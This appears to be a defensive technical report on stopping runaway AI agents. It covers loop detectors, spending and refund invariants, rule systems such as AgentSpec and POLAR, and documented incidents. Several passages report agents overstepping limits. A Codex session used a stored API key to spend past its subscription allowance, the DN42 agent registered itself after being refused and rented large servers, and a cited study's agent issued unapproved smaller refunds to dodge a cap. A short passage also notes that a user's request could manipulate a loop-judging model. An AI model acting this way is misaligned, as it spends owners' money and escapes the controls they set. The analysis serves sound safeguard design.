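A detector can also compare the results of calls. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, 30% of repeated calls returned something new, often because the agent had changed something since the first call. Comparing results would avoid flagging those calls as loops. Chen and colleagues note that the coding agent OpenHands flags a loop only when the same call returns the same result four times in a row.

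Deciding when two results are the same takes some care, because "running for 4 minutes" and "running for 5 minutes" are different texts with the same meaning for the task. An earlier version of OpenClaw's guide describes a detector that ignored details such as running times and process numbers. The detector also had separate rules for polling and for alternating calls, with a warning at 10 repetitions and a block at 20. OpenClaw has since replaced all of these with the simpler rule in the table, which never compares results.

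Alternating calls need their own rule because no two neighbouring calls are the same. If aₜ is the call at step t, an agent has been in a cycle of length p for the last n steps when

aₜ = aₜ₋ₚ for each of those n steps

With p = 2, this rule catches A-B-A-B but misses A-B-C-A-B-C. Both versions miss the reminder loop because every second call has new wording. If the rule compares only tool names, it catches the reminder loop but also flags a programmer's normal routine of editing and testing.

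*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) measured how repetitive patterns relate to success on two sets of coding tasks, Verified and Pro. Switching back and forth between tools was more common in failed runs on Verified but in successful runs on Pro. It occurred in only about 5% of runs, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. Repeated searching was more common in failed runs on both sets, but it appeared in 45% of runs on Verified and 65% on Pro, so it is a poor reason to end a run.

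*Stop Going in Circles* counts how often an agent takes the same action in the same state and treats the third time as a repeat, so it doesn't require choosing a cycle length. A cycle that alternates between two actions can therefore reach the threshold twice, once for each action.

### Similar wording

To catch reworded calls, a detector can measure how similar two texts are. A simple score is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both:

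| First call | Second call | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "remind customer about invoice 1041" | "remind customer about invoice 1042" | 4 / 6 = 0.67 |
| "refund rules for damaged goods" | "can customers return broken items" | 0 / 10 = 0 |

This score gets both pairs wrong, because the first is useful work on two invoices and the second is the same search worded differently. Comparing meanings instead of words would match the two searches, but it would probably also match the two invoices. *AgentLoop* (2026) also scores the similarity of successive results, and can then let the agent continue, have it answer from the evidence so far, or end the run.

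Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of repetition in Qwen3-8B runs with a full history. The last column is the odds of failure in tasks with that kind of repetition divided by the odds in tasks without it.

| Kind of repetition | Share of tasks | Odds ratio for failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same call, same result | 28.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new result | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Arguments alternate A-B-A | 3.3% | 3.10 |
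| Nearly the same call | 75.7% | 0.68 |

Near-identical calls were more common in tasks the agent solved, so a detector that stopped them would mostly interrupt ordinary work. Alternation was most strongly linked to failure, but it was rare, so its ratio is imprecise. New results didn't guarantee progress either (second row).

Detectors that look for repetition in the model's own text can also misfire. The forum thread *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection* describes a case where a user asked the code editor Cursor for an internet address in binary. The address contained a long run of zeros, so Cursor cut off the answer as a loop. Cursor's support staff agreed this looked like a false positive.

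### An unchanged world

A different approach is to check whether the agent's actions have changed anything. If sₜ is the state of the world after step t, the agent counts as stuck when

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ = … = sₜ₋ₖ

AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* detects loops in agents that operate a computer through its screen by checking whether the screenshot changes. This would catch an agent clicking a dead button, even if it varied its clicks. But an agent that reads 30 contracts to find a clause changes no external state and may be doing well, whereas the reminder loop adds an email to the customer's inbox every time.

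A detector can better tell repetition from progress if it measures distance from the goal, such as the amount a customer still owes or the number of tests a program still fails. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) does this for an agent that repairs programs for AI chips. The agent's harness checks whether the repairs are alternating between failed versions, stalling or no longer improving the program. It also limits the agent to 240 turns per session, 600 per task and five rounds of repair. The researchers kept those limits in every experiment because the loop would otherwise not end.

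Even a good measure can stay flat or get worse for a while. An agent that rewrites a login system may break most of its tests before it fixes them, so k has to be longer than the longest normal pause in progress.

### A second model as judge

A second model can read the recent history and judge whether the agent is stuck. Unlike the simpler rules, it can recognise rewordings and take account of the task. Gemini CLI had such a judge, but it mistook batch work, such as adding a header to many files, for loops. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, found that the judge lacked the user's request, had vague instructions, and wasn't told to compare the arguments of calls. The fix addressed all three problems, moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40, and lengthened the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10.

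Giving the judge the user's request creates a new risk, because the request may contain instructions to ignore loops. The fix puts the request inside labelled tags, which makes it harder to manipulate the judge this way but doesn't rule it out.

*TokenEconomizer* (2026) calls a judge only after a rule that takes little compute has flagged a possible loop. The judge receives a digest of the last 24 actions and instructions to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. It doesn't receive the task text, which makes that instruction more important. The same omission caused trouble in Gemini CLI.

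It is easier to judge whether an agent keeps giving the same answer than whether it is making progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a guard for agents taking tests. If an agent submits three or more answers in a row without doing any work in between, the guard uses a model to check whether the answers all mean the same thing, and ends the run if they do.

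### Forty useful calls and ten useless ones

Suppose a coding agent checks a build every 30 seconds and the build finishes after 20 minutes. That takes 40 identical calls, and the first 39 return "running". Another agent uses ten different wordings to search for a refund policy that doesn't exist. The table applies the rules above to both agents.

| Rule | 40 checks of the build | Ten reworded searches |
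| --- | --- | --- |
| opencode | Detects a loop after 1.5 minutes | Nothing |
| OpenClaw | Adds a note after 1.5 minutes and ends the turn after 10 | Nothing |
| Crush | Reports a loop after 5 minutes | Nothing |
| No change in the world for ten steps | Reports a loop after 5 minutes | Reports a loop at the tenth search |
| Gemini CLI's judge | First check comes as the build finishes | The searches end before the first check |

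Most of the rules stop the useful agent but not the useless one. The fourth rule stops both, but it would also stop an agent whose ten searches were all productive. Comparing results doesn't help with the build, because checking it returns "running" 39 times.

OpenClaw and OpenRouter let developers exempt tools that are meant to be called repeatedly. The exemption needs a deadline, or an agent could check a crashed build forever. It also works poorly when the agent checks the build through a general command line, because exempting that tool also exempts every other command it runs. OpenRouter can exempt individual commands, but someone has to list them.

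It is better to have the harness do the waiting instead of the model. The harness can offer a tool that checks the build every 30 seconds and returns only when the build finishes or a deadline passes. The model then makes one call instead of 40, which avoids sending about 2 million tokens if the history is 50,000 tokens long. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* describes a looser version, in which the harness wakes the agent at a set interval, such as every five minutes, until a stop condition applies.

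For the searches, the harness could count how many pages in each set of results are new to the agent. If the last five searches returned nothing new, another rewording is unlikely to help.

### How well detectors work

Few studies report both a detector's false alarms and its misses, and none of the documentation above gives error rates for its thresholds. *Strained Coherence* (2026) comes closest, with a detector that checks an agent's run for signs of coming failure, including but not limited to loops. It flagged 16 of 44 runs, 15 of which failed, and missed 13 of the 28 failures. In the failed runs it flagged, the first flag came a median of 84% of the way through, too late to avoid most of the cost.

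The detector raised one false alarm in 16 successful runs, but most agents fail less often than the ones in that test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of its alerts. If 20 of 1,000 runs were going to fail, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 11 of them and about 61 good runs. That is a strong reason to warn or pause an agent before ending its run, although a rate based on one false alarm is very uncertain.

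Chen and colleagues tested what happens after detection, using Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks with summarised histories.

| What the harness does | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Refuses exact repeats | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Reminds a stuck model | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Asks a stuck model to criticise its own work | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Ends the run of a stuck model | 21.7% | 13.1 |

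Ending the run saved 13% of the steps. It also lowered the success rate by 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be chance, but some loss is likely because 15% of this model's looping runs succeeded. Stronger models recover from loops more often. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 59% of the tasks in which it looped, so ending its runs at the first exact repeat would have stopped more successful runs than failed ones.

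Reminders worked much better in *RADAgent* (2026), which automates the processing of genetic data. A reminder to stop and write a summary ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The agents' different reasons for looping probably explain the difference. RADAgent's model tended to repeat a call instead of recognising that it had finished, so it only needed a prompt to stop. Qwen3-8B was often stuck on a problem it couldn't solve, and a reminder gave it no new approach. All 14 cases came from six sessions, so the success rate is a rough estimate.

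### Why no detector can always be right

A better detector could reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Alan Turing's work of 1936 led to a proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish. If a detector D could do this, someone could write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of what D predicts. The program would loop forever if D predicted that it would finish and stop if D predicted a loop, so D would be wrong either way. An agent that can write and run code can run such a program, so the proof covers agents too.

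The usual obstacle to telling repetition from progress is that the outcome depends on something the agent's history doesn't reveal. For example, whether the reminder loop ends depends on whether the customer pays. Repetition proves that a program will never finish only if the program follows fixed rules, receives nothing new from outside and returns to exactly the same state. An agent rarely meets those conditions, because its history grows and the model's output is partly random.

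A harness can always answer a bounded question about an agent's run. It can count calls to find out whether the agent has made the same one 20 times, and it can let the agent run for 100 turns to find out whether it finishes by then. *When Agents Do Not Stop* takes a similar approach to source code, checking whether a limit covers each loop instead of predicting whether the loop will end. An agent may try to work around such a limit, so the counter has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. A 100-turn limit will sometimes stop a run that would have finished on turn 101, which is another reason to save the agent's state.

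## What can stop actions that are each valid but wrong in total?

Counting repeats or errors doesn't help when an agent's calls all differ and all succeed. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an order, and a support agent later issues five refunds of $30 on it. Each refund has its own reason, such as late delivery or a damaged box, and its own idempotency key. Unless software compares the total refunded with the price, the customer gets back $150.

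A rule that an order's total refunds may not exceed the amount paid would stop the fourth refund. To apply the rule, the software needs the order's price and the earlier refunds, and none of the five requests contains either.

### Four ways a refund can go wrong

The same agent can make four different mistakes with refunds, and the safeguards from distributed systems deal fully with only one of them.

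| What the agent does | Idempotency key | Retry limit | Circuit breaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the same request again after a timeout | Stops the duplicate | Limits the number of copies | Opens only if many calls fail |
| Forgets a refund and issues it again in new words | Stops it only if the harness derives the key from the complaint | No effect | No effect |
| Issues five refunds for five different complaints | No effect | No effect | No effect |
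| Issues one refund that the customer isn't entitled to | No effect | No effect | No effect |

An idempotency key identifies a request, a retry limit counts attempts at one call, and a circuit breaker counts errors. None of them uses the price of the order, the refunds already made on it or the company's refund policy, so they can't detect when refunds that are each valid add up to the wrong total.

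A limit on calls to the refund tool works only if it matches the number of refunds the task needs. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registered an invoice and then chose the same tool again. The task needed only one write, so a limit of one call blocked the duplicate, but a limit of two let both writes through. A limit of one refund per run would also wrongly block the second refund for a customer with two broken items.

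### What a limit on the total does

The rule for the order is

earlier refunds + new refund ≤ amount paid

| Reason for the refund | Total if the refund goes through | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late delivery | $30 | Allowed |
| Damaged box | $60 | Allowed |
| Missing cable | $90 | Allowed |
| Wrong colour | $120 | Refused |
| Lower price elsewhere | $120 | Refused |

A condition like this, which must hold after every change, is called an invariant. It limits the loss but doesn't determine which refunds are justified. If the late delivery was the only genuine reason for a refund, the company has still overpaid by $60. An agent that learns why the fourth refund failed may issue a $10 refund instead, which the rule allows.

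The software has to check the total and record the refund in one step. Otherwise two agents could each find $60 of earlier refunds, each conclude that another $30 is allowed, and together bring the total to $120. A database transaction prevents this by making one agent's refund wait for the other's.

The website builder Wix enforces this limit in its refund service. According to Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, the service rejects a second full refund of the same charge but processes both copies of a partial refund. In its example, a merchant tries to refund one of four $25 items, accidentally sends the request twice, and refunds $50 instead of $25.

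To prevent this, Wix lets an app state in each request how much of the charge earlier refunds have covered. If the stated amount differs from Wix's own record, the refund fails. Wix checks this precondition when it writes the refund, so it also protects against late commits, which a lookup beforehand can't do. Suppose a $25 refund request times out, and the agent looks for the refund, finds nothing and sends another request. Both requests state an earlier total of $0, so once one succeeds, the other fails.

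Wix tells developers to skip the precondition if they look up the total immediately before the refund. Skipping it is risky for an agent whose earlier request may still arrive. But the precondition doesn't stop the five refunds, because an agent that looks up the total each time will correctly state it as $0, then $30, then $60.

### Who has to write each rule

Other controls use different facts about the order, and somebody has to choose them.

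| Control | Example | Effect on the five refunds | Who writes it | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniqueness rule | One refund per order for each type of complaint | None, because the types differ | Database designer | The same complaint under another type |
| Limit per order | Refunds may not exceed the price | Stops the fourth and fifth | Payment service or database designer | Unjustified refunds below the price |
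| Limit per customer | $50 a month | Stops all but the first | Finance or support manager | Small losses across many customers |
| Precondition | The carrier's record must show a delay | Stops a refund whose reason conflicts with the record | Someone who knows the refund policy | Facts that no system records |
| Approval | A person approves every refund after the first | Depends on the person | Manager | A pattern that the approval request doesn't show |

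A uniqueness rule makes the database reject any record with the same combination of values as an existing one. The rule stops an agent that has forgotten a refund from issuing it again in different words, provided the agent picks the same type of complaint. A manager can limit the number of refunds per customer instead of the amount, which catches many tiny refunds but counts a $1 refund the same as a $90 refund.

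The people who know these limits may never have written them down as rules. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which developers' tools must build an agent from a company's records. In one staff conversation in the benchmark, an employee explains that a customer who has reached the $30 monthly limit on fee rebates gets no more until the next month. A developer who read only the refund tool's documentation could easily miss this limit.

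A limit on each refund is easier to set than a limit on the total, but it misses more. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents with a customer who wanted a $1,200 refund, when the agent's role allowed at most $500 per call. The agent should have passed the request to someone with more authority. When the tool had no limit, one version of the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With the limit in place, no refund above $500 went through, but the agent issued nine smaller refunds that the customer had not agreed to as a substitute. Three refunds of $400 would also have stayed within the limit, even though they add up to $1,200.

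A precondition can catch a single wrong refund if the record it needs exists. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer asked for a $989.70 refund to a Mastercard. The card was in the customer's profile, so a general check for valid payment methods passed. A more specific check compared the request with the order's payment history and found that the customer had paid with a gift card. The agent explained the policy, the customer agreed, and the refund went to the gift card.

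Human approval is useful for irreversible steps, such as a bank transfer. But a manager asked to approve one $30 refund with a plausible reason will probably do so, and may do so five times for the same order. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, argues that many violations are properties of a sequence of actions, so a reviewer who examines one action may see no sign of a problem. It also warns that a large volume of requests turns approval into a rubber stamp. Each request should therefore include the order's price and earlier refunds. An outbox like Cordon's, which holds actions until the end of a task, could let the manager review all five refunds together.

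### When every agent stays within its limit

A limit per order or per customer doesn't restrict the total across a company. If a carrier's website wrongly marks 10,000 parcels as late, a group of agents could issue one $30 refund for each and lose $300,000 without breaking either limit.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company accepts at most $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A supplier's price alert then gives all the agents a reason to buy at once.

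The proposed solution is one budget that all the agents share. Before each purchase, software outside the agents estimates how much of the money the company might be unable to recover. It uses a cautious estimate of 52% of the price, although the average loss in the simulation is 25%. It allows the purchase only if

reserved + committed + new charge ≤ budget

Reserved charges cover purchases still in progress, so two agents can't use the same part of the budget. The table gives the average loss that the company couldn't recover, relative to its $250,000 limit.

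| Control | Loss relative to the limit |
| --- | --- |
| Separate limits for each agent | 2.4 times |
| Circuit breaker that reacts to losses at once | 1.03 times |
| Circuit breaker that reacts after 50 time steps | 2.2 times |
| Shared budget | 0.48 times |

With 1,000 agents, separate limits led to losses of 48 times the company's limit, while the shared budget gave the same result as before. This breaker counts losses instead of errors, so it responds to successful purchases, but only after the agents have made them.

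The shared budget also loses business. It allowed 14% of the purchases that followed the alert, and once the agents had used it up, ordinary purchases had to wait too. Its protection also depends on good estimates. When the software charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions about prices and recovery, but the advantage of checking the total before a purchase does not.

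### Knight Capital, 2012

Valid actions added up to harm at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, years before language models. The company lost over $460 million because its software kept sending stock orders after it had filled its customers' requests. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the case in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the market. It could split an order for 1,000 shares into ten orders for 100, for example. A router feature called Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg.

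In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician didn't install it on one of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg sent child orders continuously because the counter no longer worked there. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

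The router sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each parent order. Idempotency keys would not have helped, because each child order was a new request and the exchanges executed the orders correctly.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stock it had bought and owing $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning. The tool staff used to watch the positions grow didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven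 working servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 to prevent losses of this kind. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits in total. They must also reject orders that are too large, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control between the router and the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison resembles the refund rule:

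shares traded for a customer ≤ shares the customer ordered

Such a check would have worked without anyone knowing about the missed server or the old code. It has to run outside the program it limits, because an error in that program could disable an internal check, as happened with Power Peg's counter.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A limit also has to be set at the right level. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still lists unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits among the problems FINRA finds at firms.

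### AgentSpec: rules around an agent's actions

Developers can put similar checks between an agent and its tools. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language for this purpose. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an action to take when the check finds a problem. The refund limit could look like this:

| Part of the rule | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The agent is about to issue a refund |
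| Check | Earlier refunds plus this one exceed the amount paid |
| Enforcement | Ask a person before continuing |

AgentSpec can also stop the run, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider. Its rules add only milliseconds of delay. The check is ordinary program code that receives the user's request and the history of the run. That history wouldn't include a refund a colleague issued last week, so the developer has to make the check fetch it from the company's records.

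Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for agents that run code, control a household robot or drive a car. The rules caught over 90% of unsafe code and prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of robot tasks. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. All the simulated driving scenarios ended without a traffic violation.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, were less reliable. They caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For robots, they were usually right when they flagged an action but missed 29% of the unsafe cases. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as one meant to prevent harmful spills that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A newer model would probably write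 better rules, but the researchers traced some of these errors to vague requirements, which a better model can't always resolve.

The handwritten rules did well partly because the people who wrote them already had descriptions of the risks. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested AgentSpec on customer service policies with open-weight models in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. AgentSpec raised conformance from 38% to 82%, and their own system, Agent-C, reached 100%. Agent-C checks the order of calls and can query stored records, for example to compare a refund's destination with the original payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong account even though its prompt included the rule on refund destinations.

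Agent-C's 100% means that no call broke a rule the researchers had written. The system guarantees this by design, so the result doesn't show that the rules were right. The company's policy allowed refunds to an existing gift card, but the published rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. That rule alone wouldn't establish that the card belonged to the customer.

### POLAR: blocking what the agent can't undo

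A developer could avoid writing a rule for every mistake by blocking actions that nobody can reverse. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, do this with a handwritten description of each tool and the actions that could undo it. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches for a sequence of undo steps and gives each step u a score from 0 to 1. The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

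score = min φ(u)

An exact reversal usually scores close to 1, and a cancellation with a fee scores less. An action that can't be undone scores 0. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80 or has no complete sequence of undo steps.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom support. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and support type. The table shows the change for four models on a scale from 0 to 1.

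| Model | Airline | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 |

The weaker models did better on airline tasks, perhaps because POLAR blocked some of their mistakes. The stronger models did worse, and results fell most on retail tasks, where POLAR mainly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers can legitimately request. If a developer described refunds in the same way, POLAR would block all five refunds on the $100 order, including the first.

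There is little evidence that the search for undo steps caused the gains. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed so much of the description that POLAR blocked nearly every change. Qwen3 8B's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full version. Kang and colleagues also didn't label which blocked actions would have done harm, so we can't tell from the task scores how much harm POLAR prevented. Reversibility is a good basis for deciding when to ask for approval, but it doesn't distinguish a justified refund from an unjustified one.

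### Can anyone write enough rules?

One view is that semantic failures become ordinary, checkable errors once a company has written down enough rules. This view has some support, because a general rule can cover many mistakes that its author never listed. For example, one of AgentSpec's rules about pouring prevented 96 risky scenarios. The refund limit applies to any combination of reasons, and a check on Knight's router would have worked whatever caused the fault.

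The best recent evidence for this view comes from *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which used a model to turn written policies into rules that ordinary software enforces. The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The airline agent also completed more of its tasks. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of when the agent must ask the customer for confirmation, but under a looser reading the rate still fell 14-fold.

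The draft rules needed a lot of filtering. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups the agent needed for authentication. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the draft retail rules. Automatic checks repaired or rejected the defective rules before they took effect.

The opposing view is that nobody can list every rule an agent should follow, especially when its task is open-ended. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent charges Bob's card. The agent had instructions to identify the user, but no document stated that the user had to own the reservation, a rule most people would consider too obvious to write down.

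Quan and colleagues used a model to search for such rules in instructions, tool descriptions and its general knowledge of each business. One kind of rule it looked for covers an agent issuing several compensation certificates for one incident, where each is acceptable but together they exceed a limit. The search produced 551 rules for three simulated support services. Agents running on one model broke 89 of them, and agents running on another broke 121. In about 60% of the runs with a violation, the final records did not show it, so a rule that checks only totals and balances would have missed those cases.

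This result supports both sides. Software can find many unwritten rules, but a simple service had far more of them than its developers had listed, and nothing shows that 551 is all of them. Quan and colleagues also had to discard rules that relied on information the services didn't store. One required passengers to be eligible to travel, but the airline's data had no field for eligibility. Similarly, no rule can check whether a customer's box arrived damaged if the only evidence is the customer's message.

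Even a good rule can block a legitimate payment. In a banking test, one rule that NOMOS produced allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. It stopped every payment to an attacker's account in 288 trials. It also refused a genuine bill, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. In eight trials, the agent followed an attacker's instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

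For a narrow job such as refunds, the first view seems largely right, because the company already records prices, payments and deliveries. But an agent with a broad instruction such as "keep our customers happy" can do harm that no record captures. A limit on total spending would still restrict the money it could lose, but not the number of tactless emails it could send.

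## What happened in documented runaway incidents, and what would have stopped them?

A limit on total spending would have reduced the losses in most of the runaway incidents that owners and journalists described in 2026, provided it covered the route through which the agent spent the money. In one case, an agent spent past a limit its owner had set. A few owners published bills or log extracts to support their accounts, but other well-known stories come from a single website or have no traceable source.

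### A ledger entry that an agent couldn't fix

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an incident at an unnamed global financial services company that used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent reached a corrupted null value (null marks an empty field), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

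Churchill attributes the case to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) and to a news story about it, Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigates incidents for its clients, which makes it a better source than most. But Churchill's account is second-hand, and Churchill doesn't say whether the calls were identical or who stopped the run.

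The figures imply more than four calls a second, at an average of $3.33 each. A model that waits for each result before choosing its next call could hardly work that fast, so the agent was probably making calls in parallel or running a script. The table shows how much it would have spent under different controls, assuming its actual spending was spread evenly over a full hour.

| Control | Time until it stops the agent | Calls | Cost |
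| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 budget, checked before each call | 7 seconds | 30 | $100 |
| Limit of 200 calls | 48 seconds | 200 | $667 |
| Alert that someone acts on after ten minutes | 10 minutes | 2,500 | $8,333 |
| Daily cost report | Too late | 15,000 | $50,000 |

Churchill recommends a ceiling that the software checks before each paid action. A limit on failures could have stopped the run sooner, because this is one of the few incidents in which a tool returned an error. If the harness had allowed three failed corrections per record and then passed the record to a person, the run would have ended almost at once. A circuit breaker on the formatting tool alone might not have helped, since the agent could look for another way to correct the record. An idempotency key would at most have prevented identical ledger entries.

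None of the spending limits would have protected the ledger, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases and 30 calls are enough to damage many records. Churchill suggests that such an agent should only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies.

### Large servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), member Lan Tian describes an agent with the username JertLinc3522. On 9 May 2026, the agent asked an administrator to register it so that it could index the network, and said its user's AWS key would expire the following week. Members told it to follow the registration guide and closed the request. The agent then submitted its own registration and set up servers on AWS. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours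 and received a bill for $6,531.30.

Lan Tian dealt with the agent directly and is a good source for what it wrote, but had no access to the operator's AWS account. In *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, Cross (2026) reports that the agent rented five 48-processor servers for a job that a $10-a-month server could do. The deployment produced errors, and the agent kept deploying the same template, which created more servers and load balancers each time. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. However, Cross wrongly names Lan Tian as the agent's operator, so the other details need support from another source.

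The size of the bill provides a little. Five servers running for 24 hours make 120 server-hours, so if they were the whole cost, each would have cost

$6,531 / 120 = $54 an hour

That is many times what a server of this size costs to rent, so most of the bill came from something else. Duplicate deployments or network traffic could explain it. AWS charges for data that leaves its network, and Lan Tian's post has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". Members also tried to keep the agent busy with tarpits, which feed automated visitors endless text.

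If Cross is right about the duplicates, idempotency would have helped more in this incident than in any of the others. The agent intended one deployment, so a harness that assigned one idempotency key to that step could have recognised every later attempt as a repeat. If a deployment had stopped halfway, the harness would also have had to remove what was left behind before trying again or, after the second failure, ask the operator what to do.

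Restricting the agent's access would have stopped the incident even earlier. InfoQ (2026) traces the incident to a single credential that could rent anything, with no spending limit. It recommends an account-wide rule that blocks expensive server types, which would have stopped the agent's first request. An agent could still rent hundreds of small servers under this rule, so the account also needs a limit on the number of servers.

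InfoQ also recommends an alert whenever an agent starts a server or a deployment, because budget controls react only once the charges reach the bill. It favours short-lived credentials too, but these need to expire within hours. This agent ran up the bill in a day, and its key had about a week left before it expired.

### Spending that went around a limit

The best documented case comes from a developer who published billing figures and extracts from the agent's transcript. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes how the developer split a large image and video analysis between ten sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in July 2026. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, and each had instructions to keep working until its batch was complete.

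One session wrote scripts that used a key from the application's settings file to send its work to OpenAI's API, which charges for every request. On 19 July the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They also used a Google key from the same file, but the company's application used that key too, so dev112 couldn't work out the agent's share of Google's bill.

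According to dev112, the session used the metered API because it had used up its subscription allowance. The published extracts don't establish that the allowance ran out first. Their line numbers put the first script at the start of the saved transcript and the message about the usage limit at the end. The session may have reached the limit more than once, or it may have used the metered API for another reason, such as speed.

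The scripts seem to have worked through different files, with a default of three attempts. Each request still served the task, so this was not runaway repetition in the strict sense, and an idempotency key, a retry limit or a loop detector would not have stopped it. The developer had approved the work but not this way of paying for it. The instructions prohibited using the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the API.

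The subscription allowance stopped the session's own model calls but not the scripts the session had started. The company had also set a monthly spending limit of $600 at OpenAI, with alerts at 80% and 100%, but its July bill was $812.47. dev112 concludes that the OpenAI limit behaved like a notification.

Even a strict limit of $600 would have saved only $212, less than half of that day's spending, because other work that month had cost about $359. It might also have cut off the application, which read the same settings file. A separate key with its own hard limit of $50 would have been better, because it would have stopped the scripts after about 210 requests at the average of 24 cents each. Keeping the keys out of the agent's folder would have prevented the scripts from making any requests.

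Codex's request log contained none of the metered calls, because separate programs had made them. dev112 noticed the traffic on the billing dashboard, then stopped the Codex processes and replaced the keys. dev112 now also instructs agents not to use paid services and to stop when they reach a usage limit. These instructions are easy to add and would probably have worked here, but they depend on the model following them for the whole run.

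### Loops that ended with an allowance, and one that didn't

*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a true loop. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, reinstalled the Codex app after a fault erased its chats and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent then reviewed the same data over and over on a computer at home while Albergotti travelled in Europe. OpenAI charged the card another $5 each time the account ran out of credit, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500.

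Each $5 charge paid for new credit, so no idempotency key could have blocked it as a duplicate. The agent's calls presumably succeeded, so a circuit breaker would not have tripped. A detector that compared the data the agent was reading with what it had read before might well have caught the loop on its first day. The simplest safeguard was a limit on automatic top-ups, which Albergotti had never set. A limit of $50 a month would have stopped the agent after ten charges.

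The account is first-hand, but its explanation of the cause is weak. Albergotti got the explanation that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally" from Codex, and a model's description of an earlier run isn't good evidence of why it went wrong.

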